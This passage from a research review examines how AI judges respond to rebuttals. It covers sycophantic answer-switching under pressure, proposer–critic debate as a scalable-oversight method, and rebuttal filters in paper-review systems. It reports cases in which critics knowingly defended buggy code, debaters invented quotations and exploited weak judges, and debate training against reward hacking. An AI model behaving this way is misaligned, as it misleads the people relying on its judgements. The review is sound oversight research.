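Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, provide more direct evidence. They tested eight models: DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, three versions of GPT-4.1 and three Llama models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets, which covered common sense, logic, medicine and other academic subjects. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one the other's answer and asked it to choose again. The first answer was correct in about half of these cases, and the rival answer was correct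 in the rest. The rival's reasoning was its own attempt at the question, not a rebuttal written in response to the first answer.

In some conditions, the rival answer came as a follow-up message from a user, either alone or with its full reasoning. In another, the model acted as a judge and saw both answers together. The table shows results averaged over the eight models, with *c* and *d*′ calculated from those averages. *F* is now the share of wrong first answers that the model gave up, and *T* is the share of correct first answers it gave up.

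| How the rival answer arrived | *F* | *T* | *c* | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up, answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | −0.73 | 0.50 |
| Follow-up, full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | +0.15 | 0.54 |
| Both answers together | 55.7% | 31.1% | −0.18 | 0.64 |

Adding reasoning to the follow-up had much the same effect as adding explanations in JUPE. The models switched answers far more often but were only slightly better at switching when they should. They switched away from 45.2% of their correct answers when given detailed reasoning for a wrong one.

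Models switched 43.6% of the time when they saw both answers together, compared with 56.1% after a follow-up. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (56.5% versus 86.0%). GPT-4.1 switched less often than average in both conditions (26.5% versus 36.2%). GPT-4o mini was the only model to switch more often when it saw both answers together. Most of the average difference came from a change in the criterion, though discriminability also improved slightly.

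The quality of the reasoning still mattered. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both sides' reasoning on a 25-point scale in 319 of the follow-up cases. On average, the rival's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher when models switched answers, and their own scored 2.6 points higher when they didn't. But the scorer was also an AI judge, so weak but plausible arguments may have swayed its scores too.

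### When the opponent keeps arguing

The models in that experiment are now fairly old and faced only one challenge at a time. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, under repeated challenges. The tasks included deciding whether a chatbot's response was harmful and whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers mostly picked borderline cases. After the judge gave a verdict, each challenge argued for the opposite verdict.

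Repeating the question or trivially changing the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A single scripted challenge altered 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on average and 32% of GPT-5's. After ten turns with another model that adapted its arguments to the conversation, judges had changed 54.5% of their yes-or-no verdicts, and 44.5% of their verdicts on a five-point scale had moved by at least two points. The headline range of 62% to 91%, depending on the task, is higher because it counts every verdict that at least one of three such models changed.

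A consistent judge is not necessarily hard to persuade. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent judge when nobody argued with it, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure predicted later changes better than a single judge's inconsistency across repeated answers, with correlations averaging 0.59 and 0.42 in magnitude, respectively.

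Most changes were for the worse. Between 56% and 63% of those that followed scripted challenges moved the judge away from the correct verdict, as did 70% of those that followed adaptive ones. That might seem to conflict with Kim and Khashabi's results, in which models gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones. But their models started with a correct answer only half the time. If a judge starts out right with probability *a*, a challenge changes its accuracy by

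(1 − *a*) × *F* − *a* × *T*

Follow-ups with full reasoning improve a judge's accuracy only if its initial accuracy, *a*, is below about 60%. A judge that starts at 75% would correct 17 verdicts in every 100 but change 34 from right to wrong, even though it is more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. When the judge sees both answers together, the break-even point is about 64%.

An opponent who objects to everything can therefore make a fairly accurate judge worse. This is less of a problem if the critic can agree with a correct answer, as in proposer–critic debate, or if the other side can respond. The judges in *Jagged Judges* heard from only one side after their first verdict.

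### People who checked for themselves

Human judges can look things up instead of relying on the argument they are given. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people did this and became more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

In the experiment, described in a 2025 preprint by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

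Participants with the list chose the correct answer 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. The list apparently wasn't enough to improve participants' accuracy, even though experts had judged that, whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one point on its list was likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

In an earlier experiment in the same preprint, 192 participants discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read an AI-written argument for each answer. Reading both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but it made participants less inclined to follow the model. Their odds on the model's preferred answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other group. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that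 comparison.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to these simple methods and say the results reveal little about scalable oversight in general (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors).

### Changes to how judges see rebuttals

These experiments support several design choices, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Design choice | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
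| Show the judge both sides at once | Yes, but together with removing the conversation |
| Remove conversational framing | Partly |
| Keep the answer and the argument separate | Yes, on six AI judges |
| Record a verdict before the judge reads the argument | No |
| Measure acceptance of true and false claims separately | Researchers have used it to measure judges, not to improve them |

Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition put both answers in one prompt and also removed the user who challenged the model. Either change could have caused the improvement. A useful further test would present both answers at once within a conversation, or one after the other without a user.

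Their other results suggest that framing matters by itself. Models switched answers 24.1% of the time when a follow-up presented a rival answer without reasons and asked them to assess it. When a user asserted what the answer should be, also without reasons, models switched 84.5% of the time and gave up three-quarters of their correct answers. The prompts differed in more than tone, since only the first told the model to consider its earlier analysis. A system can easily do both by labelling a rebuttal as material to assess and reminding the judge to weigh it against the rest of the case.

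Cai and colleagues found that plain explanations raised ratings of wrong answers by 22.7 points out of 100 when the answer and explanation ran together in a single response, compared with 14.1 points when they were in separate fields. Keeping a rebuttal separate from the claim it attacks might help in the same way, though nobody has tried this.

Recording a verdict first is the least certain of these choices. The closest test is JUPE's instruction to determine an answer before judging. It helped slightly, but the explanation was already in the prompt and the judge didn't write its answer down. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments gave estimates beforehand, so there was no comparison group that hadn't. The judges in *Jagged Judges* had also stated their verdicts, and still changed many of them. An early verdict may therefore do little to protect a judge from weak arguments,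 but it lets researchers see whether an argument moved the judge towards or away from the truth.

Researchers can test whether rebuttals are informative by measuring judges' rejection rates for true and false claims separately. Judges would assess a set of claims with known answers, once without rebuttals and once with them. Informative rebuttals should raise the rejection of false claims much more than that of true ones, and *d*′ should increase. If both rates rise together and *d*′ stays the same, the rebuttals have only made the judges more sceptical. The test needs a fairly large set of claims. With 25 false claims, as in Ought's experiment, a rejection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the whole effect of plain explanations in JUPE. With 100 false claims, the margin is still about 10 points.

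## Proposer–critic debate on code and logic puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal came close to running this test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They collected answers whose correctness they could look up, then had a judge assess the same answers with and without a critic. In experiments with QuALITY stories, debaters can reveal passages the judge hasn't seen. Here the judge saw the whole task, so the critic could help only by checking the answer better than the judge would alone.

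### The protocol

1. The proposer, a language model, writes a solution.
2. The critic, which runs on the same model, reads the solution, reasons about it, and states whether it agrees or disagrees.
3. Both make speeches over two rounds. They speak simultaneously, so each can answer only what the other said in earlier rounds. Neither may change position.
4. A weaker model from the same family decides whether the solution is correct and, separately, whether the critic's stance is.

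The debate tests the claim that the solution is correct. The critic is told that it loses if it approves a wrong solution or objects to a correct one.

The main comparison is a consultancy in which only the proposer speaks, defending its own solution rather than an assigned one. Two shorter formats leave out the speeches. The judge sees only the solution in one, and also sees the critic's stance and reasoning in the other.

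The code tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

The researchers had stopped using another collection, BigCodeBench, because its answer key was unreliable. One task asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. In earlier debates, judges approved sensible programs that then failed tests like this one, and the apparent false-positive rate reached 90%. An automated review found problems in 57% of the collection's 1,140 tasks.

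### Measuring the judge with macro-F1

A judge who accepted every answer that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to the puzzles would be correct about 61% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which counts acceptances and rejections equally. For acceptances, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same formula gives an F1 for rejections, where precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge who accepts everything gets a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

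The largest code experiment paired Qwen3.5-122B, as proposer and critic, with the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge.

| Out of 100 answers | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Right, rejected | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Wrong, accepted | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| F1 for acceptances | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for rejections | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

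(These figures combine the published error rates with the proposer's accuracy of 73.7%.)

Nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. The judge accepted 61% of wrong answers after consultancy and 33% after debate, and rejected about 5% of right answers in both cases. Discriminability, *d*′, rose from about 1.4 to 2.1. The plain explanations in JUPE had barely changed *d*′, so the critic contributed something that those explanations didn't.

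False positives are especially harmful if the judge's verdicts serve as rewards for training another model, because they reward that model for flawed work.

### Which pairings benefited

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solve rate alone, debater / judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, solution alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.86 | 0.66 | +14.0 points |
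| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.72 | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.74 | 0.62 | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.79 | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.2 points |

(The critic's scores follow from the published shares of right and wrong stances.)

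Debate helped three pairings and made no detectable difference to the other two, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points in those two. A simpler judge prompt cut the Qwen3.5-122B gain to 7.3 points, so the overall range of gains is about 7 to 16 points. In the three pairings that debate helped, false positives as a share of all verdicts fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and false negatives fell slightly or stayed level.

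Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge must check what the critic says. The table supports the first condition. On the three successful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was 12 to 19 points higher than the unaided judge's. For the smaller Qwen models, the two were almost equal. Elasky and colleagues call the gap for gpt-oss slightly negative, but based on the error rates they report, the 120B critic scored about 6 points below the unaided 20B judge.

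Whether debate works depends on how well the critic checks solutions compared with the judge. It doesn't depend simply on whether the debaters are better at checking solutions than at producing them, because all the debater models were, even in the pairings where debate failed.

More argument in general doesn't explain the gain either. The researchers tried a double consultancy on the two Qwen code pairings, in which two consultants each solved the problem and defended their own answer. Compared with having one consultant, the judge in the larger pairing did about as well, and the judge in the smaller pairing did 5.6 points worse.

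### Did the judges check the critic's claims?

When a critic claims that a program fails on an input of zero, the judge can work out what the program does with zero or just note that the critic raised the concern. To distinguish the two, the researchers had Claude Opus read the judges' responses and record whether each judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule from the examples. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done such work.

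| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge checked 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. Adding a critic apparently made it check less often. Nobody compared the AI reviewer's labels with a person's. Each figure for the code judges is based on 51 to 89 responses, but a drop that large is unlikely to be noise.

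In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct answer was 1. The critic disagreed with the solution and named this input in its last speech, but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for zero, which the program did not have. The judge then accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

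Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a mediocre critic, or whether one that doesn't could do well just by copying an excellent critic.

Even the successful judges show signs of copying the critic. Their macro-F1 in debate was within about 3 points of the critic's. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post that the same researchers rewrote in June 2026, concludes that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which would explain part of that drop. Copying is possible despite the 98% verification rate, because that rate covers only correct verdicts, and a judge can trace a program at length and still reach the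 critic's conclusion.

### The critic's opening and the later rounds

Elasky and colleagues use "rebuttal" only for the two rounds of speeches. But an objection in the critic's opening is also a rebuttal, and the openings accounted for nearly all of the debate's effect.

| Judge | Macro-F1, solution alone | With the critic's opening | With two rounds of speeches as well | Verdicts the speeches left unchanged |
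|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 86.6% |

The speeches changed Qwen3-4B's verdicts the most, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but they did not make it more accurate. For the three judges that benefited from debate, leaving out the speeches would have cut the estimated cost by half to three-quarters.

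The rules may partly explain this result, since a critic that realised its mistake in the first round had to keep defending it. The result provides little evidence about later rounds in which a debater can concede.

### Two wrong answers that the critic approved

The paper's main example of a successful code debate concerns a program for building trees. The program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*. It must connect *n* points in a tree so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*, or print "No" if this is impossible. (A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it.) The total is smallest in a star graph, where every other point hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then contains all *n* points and each of the others contains one, so the total is

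*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1

The smallest possible total for three points is therefore 5. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but it should have rejected all totals below 2*n* − 1. Given three points and a requested total of 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree whose total was 5.

Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. After the debate, it tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 itself, found the output was wrong and rejected the program.

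According to the paper's summary, the critic argued from the star graph and the judge then checked the argument. In the full transcript, however, the critic had agreed with the proposer. Its opening listed *n* = 2 and *s* = 2 among the inputs that the program handled correctly, although no such tree exists. Then some of its private reasoning leaked into its first speech. There it worked out the 2*n* − 1 bound, found that the program would fail on that input, recalled its instruction to present its position as correct, and went on to defend the program. The proposer seems to have read this, since its next speech dismissed the same input as an extreme edge case. The judge, which marked both sides wrong, may also have got the idea from the leak.

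The paper gives a similar example from ARC-AGI-2, in which Opus 4.6 got 165 of a grid's 400 cells wrong. The critic suspected that the proposer had wrongly pasted a second copy of the input into the bottom-right corner, but it dropped the objection and agreed because it couldn't produce a better grid. The judge went back to the objection, checked it against the five worked examples, and rejected the answer.

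In both examples, the critic endorsed a wrong answer but the judge still found the flaw, apparently by following up a doubt that the critic had set aside. A system that passed on only the critic's verdict would have lost that doubt. One remedy that might be worth testing is to show the judge which objections the critic considered and why it dropped them, particularly when the judge does its own checking.

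### Mistakes in the checking

Critics approved wrong solutions more often than they objected to correct ones. Approvals of wrong solutions made up 7–20% of the critics' stances, depending on the pairing. Mistaken objections made up 0.8–1.7% on the puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on code. A false account of what code does can sound convincing to a judge that doesn't run the program.

In one puzzle, an Opus critic worked out the right rule and predicted a row identical to the proposer's. It then misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7 and objected that 7 was not a permitted colour. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated the objection. In a code problem, a Qwen critic traced a correct program by hand but left out the step that reduces a counter at the end of each loop, so it got −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same calculation.

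Judges made this kind of mistake too. In another Qwen debate, the proposer's program passed all ten tests and the critic correctly agreed with it. The judge overruled them both, claiming that the program would use −1 as a list index, which in Python means the last item, and so overwrite the wrong entry. The preceding line of code prevented that. The judge then traced one of the sample inputs twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

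The judge's prompt may have encouraged this. It told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work, verify the solution independently and give a concrete failing input before rejecting it. These instructions can push a judge to find a failing input and lead it to invent one.

### How much the gain depends on the setup

Elasky and colleagues reran the judging of the Qwen3.5-122B debates with a simpler prompt and with a stronger judge, the 122B model itself.

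| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points |

The gain shrinks because the judge does better after consultancy, while its score after debate hardly changes. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain is no longer statistically significant. About half of the original 14 points came from a prompt that made the judge do worse after consultancy, and the researchers treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate. The gpt-oss judge, however, did worse with a simpler prompt in every format, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in a readable form.

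The paper left out mathematics because grading only the final answer can hide bad reasoning. In one trial debate, the proposer's final answer was right, but the critic had accepted the step it depended on without scrutiny. The later forum post does add mathematics, with improved answer keys for one of its three problem sets.

| Mathematics, macro-F1 | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
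|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy, which makes five successes among eight pairings. But consultancy is a weak baseline here. All three judges did worse after hearing the consultants than they had with the solution alone, mostly because the consultants talked them into accepting wrong answers. Compared with the solution alone, debate helped only the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, made no difference for gpt-oss, and hurt the smallest judge.

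### The dispute over macro-F1

A commenter on the post, Julian, who had worked on zero-sum debate, objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in equal numbers. If half the answers are right and two judges guess at random, the one who accepts 50% of answers gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the one who accepts 90% gets about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so debate could score higher without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

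Elasky and colleagues accepted that the paper should have addressed this bias, and calculated its size. In the main Qwen code experiment, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. The objection was fair, but the bias accounts for only about 1 of the 14 points, so it doesn't overturn the result. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three pairings from the paper, but did not rise significantly on the other two.

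Julian also complained that a critic that may agree is not really an opponent, so the protocol looked more like a grader with extra scaffolding. The researchers conceded that it was not adversarial. Their experiment can't show how a judge would cope with a critic trying to mislead it. Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family and might share blind spots. The researchers thought this likely and promised to test pairings from different families.

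### Rebuttals during training

Speeches that change no verdicts could still help in training, since a debater who expects a reply may learn to write a better opening. Elasky and colleagues did no training, but other researchers have.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama model to debate QuALITY questions against copies of itself. At each of the model's turns, they sampled two speeches, played out the rest of the debate from each, and recorded the judge's final confidence in the model's side. They then trained the model to favour the speech that led to higher confidence, without telling it which answers were correct.

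The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. The trained model also quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Training consultants in the same way did not improve accuracy. They quoted less, and 98% of the quoted text in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

The debaters' replies to each other contributed little even here. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Replying to the opponent could therefore account for at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.

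*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests later rounds more directly, on mathematics. One Gemini model learned to play both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a solver trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained with the answer key. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought no further benefit with the ordinary judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the reply helped, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no reply.

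With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver replied in capital letters. Critics with no length limit won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a similar problem in work by Wells and colleagues, where training raised accuracy but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

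Training also made the critic less likely to agree with the solver. One prompt in the Gemini experiment told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it was rewarded only when the judge sided against the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything. Elasky and colleagues propose a different reward scheme for their own protocol, in which one side gains and the other loses if they disagree. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if the answer is wrong. A critic would then have no reason to attack a solution it believed to be correct, but the researchers have not yet trained a model this way.

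## Rebuttals as a filter on criticisms of scientific papers

In proposer–critic debate, the critic's objection is the rebuttal. Some systems that review scientific papers instead treat the objection as the claim under test. One model criticises a paper, and another rebuts the criticism on the authors' behalf. A weak rebuttal lets an invalid criticism through, and a misleading one can remove a valid criticism.

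Human reviewers make enough invalid criticisms to justify a filter. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, had a language model check reviewers' criticisms of 101 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Of the concrete criticisms, which the paper itself could settle, the paper clearly refuted 18.2%. The model had to support a refutation with at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and software confirmed that the words were there. One reviewer was surprised that a paper didn't mention a study by de Haan and colleagues, which it discusses by name. (The check used the final versions of the papers, so authors may have added some of the missing material after the review.)

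Quotations suit this kind of rebuttal. In Ought's experiment, the rebutter often needed to show that evidence was missing, which a quotation can't do. Here the reviewer says that something is missing, and the rebutting model only has to find and quote it.

### DIAGPaper

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGPaper*, describe a system in which every criticism has to get past a model of the authors:

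1. One model reads the paper and writes questions that suit it, such as whether the improvements are statistically significant. A separate reviewer model takes each question and lists weaknesses, noting where in the paper each one occurs.
2. An author model checks each weakness against the full paper. It grades the weakness as fully valid, partially valid or invalid, and the evidence for it as substantial, moderate, or weak or absent. The two models can argue for up to three rounds. If the combined score is then below 0.4, the system drops the weakness.
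3. The system ranks the remaining weaknesses by severity and shows the user the worst ones.

The author model both rebuts each criticism and grades it, with no separate judge, so grades from the side defending the paper determine which criticisms survive. These grades also make up half of the severity score, so they influence the order of the surviving criticisms.

Zou and colleagues set the 0.4 threshold by looking at which reviews had led real authors to revise their papers. This may make the filter too lenient, because authors sometimes make changes to satisfy a reviewer they think is wrong.

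Even so, only 40% of the initial weaknesses pass the filter on average. For a paper on language models for antibodies, 12 reviewer models produced 36 weaknesses and the system kept 14. One of the discarded criticisms, which scored 0.32, was that the paper hadn't considered other ways of pre-training the model. The author model replied that the paper justified its choice and tested it, and that leaving out some alternatives doesn't make a design bad.

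### How much the author model helps

Zou and colleagues tested the system on ReviewCritique, a set of 100 papers for which area chairs (the senior reviewers who oversee other reviewers) had labelled each part of the human reviews valid or invalid. They measured how closely the system's criticisms matched the valid ones. The full system had an F1 of 50.2. Removing the author model lowered this to 45.2, a bigger drop than removing any other part caused. GPT-4o alone scored 46.2, so the system's advantage over a single model seems to depend on the rebuttals. Zou and colleagues don't give precision and recall separately for this comparison, but the improvement is probably mostly in precision, since deleting criticisms can't raise recall.

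The 364 invalid comments allow a more direct test, because a good filter should make the system's output less like them. Low overlap can also come from producing nonsense, so Zou and colleagues adjust for how well a system matches the valid comments:

score = (F1 on invalid comments) / (precision × recall on valid comments)

Lower is better. DIAGPaper scored 14.9 and GPT-4o 18.8. The results table omits DIAGPaper's F1 on invalid comments, but the formula gives it. (The published scores are 1,000 times the formula's result when all the inputs are percentages.)

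0.01492 × 51.21 × 52.32 ≈ 40.0

GPT-4o, a single model with no opponent, had a 41.1 overlap with invalid criticisms, and DIAGPaper's overlap was almost as high even with the author model. About nine-tenths of the improvement in the adjusted score came from matching valid comments better.

Three PhD students also checked 50 criticisms that no human reviewer had made. They judged 88.9% of DIAGPaper's criticisms valid, the same share as for Reviewer2, a single-model system without rebuttals. The 50 criticisms came from five systems, so each percentage is probably based on about ten criticisms.

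DIAGPaper's most common failure, at 71.4% of its errors, was asking too much of a paper, for example by demanding large additional experiments. The author model is poorly suited to catching this because it checks whether a criticism has support in the paper, and a complaint that an experiment is missing is usually accurate. Deciding whether the paper needed that experiment takes judgement, and quotations from the paper can't settle it.

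### Tree-of-Concerns

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) presents a system that looks for limitations a paper's authors haven't acknowledged. Unlike DIAGPaper, it separates rebutting from judging.

1. Five sceptic models examine the paper separately, looking at its scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each makes one criticism and supports it with a quotation.
2. An advocate responds for the authors. It can concede the point, clarify something or rebut the criticism with a quotation of its own.
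3. The sceptic revises the criticism or withdraws it.
4. A moderator reads the exchange and rules the criticism valid, deflected or unclear. If a valid criticism seems to have more to it, the moderator opens up to two narrower ones, which go through the same debate.
5. A panel reviews every criticism that survives. It is really a single model told to consider all five perspectives. It can endorse a criticism, merge it, lower its severity, move it to another category or reject it.

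The accompanying benchmark, ToC-Bench, contains 414 papers and 1,905 reference limitations. About half the limitations come from peer reviews and half from later papers that cite the original. The researchers removed limitations that the original authors had already admitted, then tested the system on 100 of the papers.

In the table below, coverage is the share of reference limitations that match one of a system's ten top-ranked criticisms. Precision is the share of a system's criticisms that match a reference limitation, and each limitation can match only one criticism.

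| System | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 18.6% | 14.4% |
| DIAGPaper, reimplemented | 14.5% | 11.7% |
| One sceptic reasoning step by step, no debate | 32.6% | 22.5% |
| Tree-of-Concerns with one general sceptic | 7.6% | 24.0% |
| Tree-of-Concerns without narrower criticisms or panel | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| Tree-of-Concerns without panel | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| Tree-of-Concerns, full | 36.1% | 40.3% |

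The full system's precision was nearly 18 points higher than the best baseline's, the single sceptic, and its coverage was 3.5 points higher. The full system cost about $2.40 per paper, and the single sceptic cost $0.08.

### A debate about an audio paper

In one of the printed debates, the scope sceptic examined a paper on DDSP, a method for generating audio. It objected to the abstract's claims of "broad applicability" and "high-fidelity generation" because the experiments cover only singing and instruments such as the violin, playing one note at a time.

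The advocate acknowledged the concern but said the paper presents broader applicability as a direction and doesn't claim to have demonstrated it. The sceptic then sharpened its criticism, arguing that even for audio, the tests were too narrow to justify the phrase "high-fidelity generation". The moderator ruled this a valid, major limitation and opened two narrower criticisms.

One criticism was that DDSP builds sounds from harmonics and noise, which rules out drums and several notes at once. The advocate did offer a rebuttal to this one, distinguishing the general DDSP software library from the narrower model tested in the paper. The sceptic reworded the criticism, and it survived. The other criticism was that the paper claims high-fidelity generation but tests only single notes, which almost exactly repeated the revised parent criticism. The panel endorsed all three criticisms.

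The debate made the original criticism more specific but hardly tested whether the criticism was right, because the advocate conceded the main point in its first sentence. The benchmark has only one reference limitation about DDSP's claims of generality and its narrow tests, so at most one of the two nearly identical criticisms can count towards precision.

### Does the debate remove invalid criticisms?

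The panel rejected only two of the 908 criticisms it reviewed (0.2%). The researchers take this as confirmation that the debates had already removed the invalid ones. But the debates removed few criticisms. Only 13.6% of nodes (criticisms that entered a debate) ended as deflected, whereas DIAGPaper's author model helped remove about 60% of the weaknesses raised.

Some of the deflected nodes never contained a criticism. In the two withdrawals that *Tree-of-Concerns* describes, the theory sceptic found no theorems to question in the DDSP paper, and the methodology sceptic found no experiments to question in a purely theoretical paper. Both sensibly stopped, but not because a rebuttal had defeated a criticism.

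The researchers' own error analysis shows that the panel was lenient. They read 100 of the system's final criticisms that hadn't matched a reference limitation. Of these, 20 repeated something the paper's authors had already acknowledged and 13 were factually wrong. Under the paper's own rules, the panel should have rejected both kinds. Unmatched criticisms make up about 60% of the output, so even if every matched one was sound, roughly

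0.60 × (20% + 13%) ≈ 20%

of the final criticisms should have gone. The panel's instructions may explain why it let them through. They tell the panel that the criticism "passed debate and was ruled 'valid'", and they include the moderator's reasons. Plausible explanations made the judges in JUPE accept more wrong answers, and this panel gets one with every criticism. A better test of the panel would withhold the moderator's verdict and mix in some criticisms already known to be invalid.

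Still, the panel raised precision from 34.6% to 40.3%, probably by removing duplicates. The system produced 605 quotations without the panel and 519 with it, a drop of 14%. If the number of criticisms fell by the same proportion and every match survived, precision would rise to 34.6% / 0.858, or 40.3%, which is the published figure. The panel could therefore have raised precision this much without recognising any invalid criticisms.

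### An advocate that often concedes

In all three debates printed in the main text, the advocate's reply begins by agreeing with the sceptic. It is instructed to acknowledge a limitation honestly if the paper doesn't address it. This is reasonable, because an advocate that disputed every criticism would sometimes persuade the moderator to dismiss a valid one. Three chosen examples can't show how often the advocate concedes. Its output includes a yes-or-no field for acknowledging the criticism, so the researchers could have counted the concessions, but they give no figure.

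An honest advocate can still concede too much if it hasn't seen the whole paper. The system cut each paper to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, much shorter than most conference papers. If the answer to a criticism is in the missing text, the advocate will report that there is none. Limitations sections usually come near the end, so the cut could account for some of the 20 criticisms that repeated limitations the authors had already acknowledged. The researchers instead attribute these criticisms to loosely worded or scattered acknowledgements.

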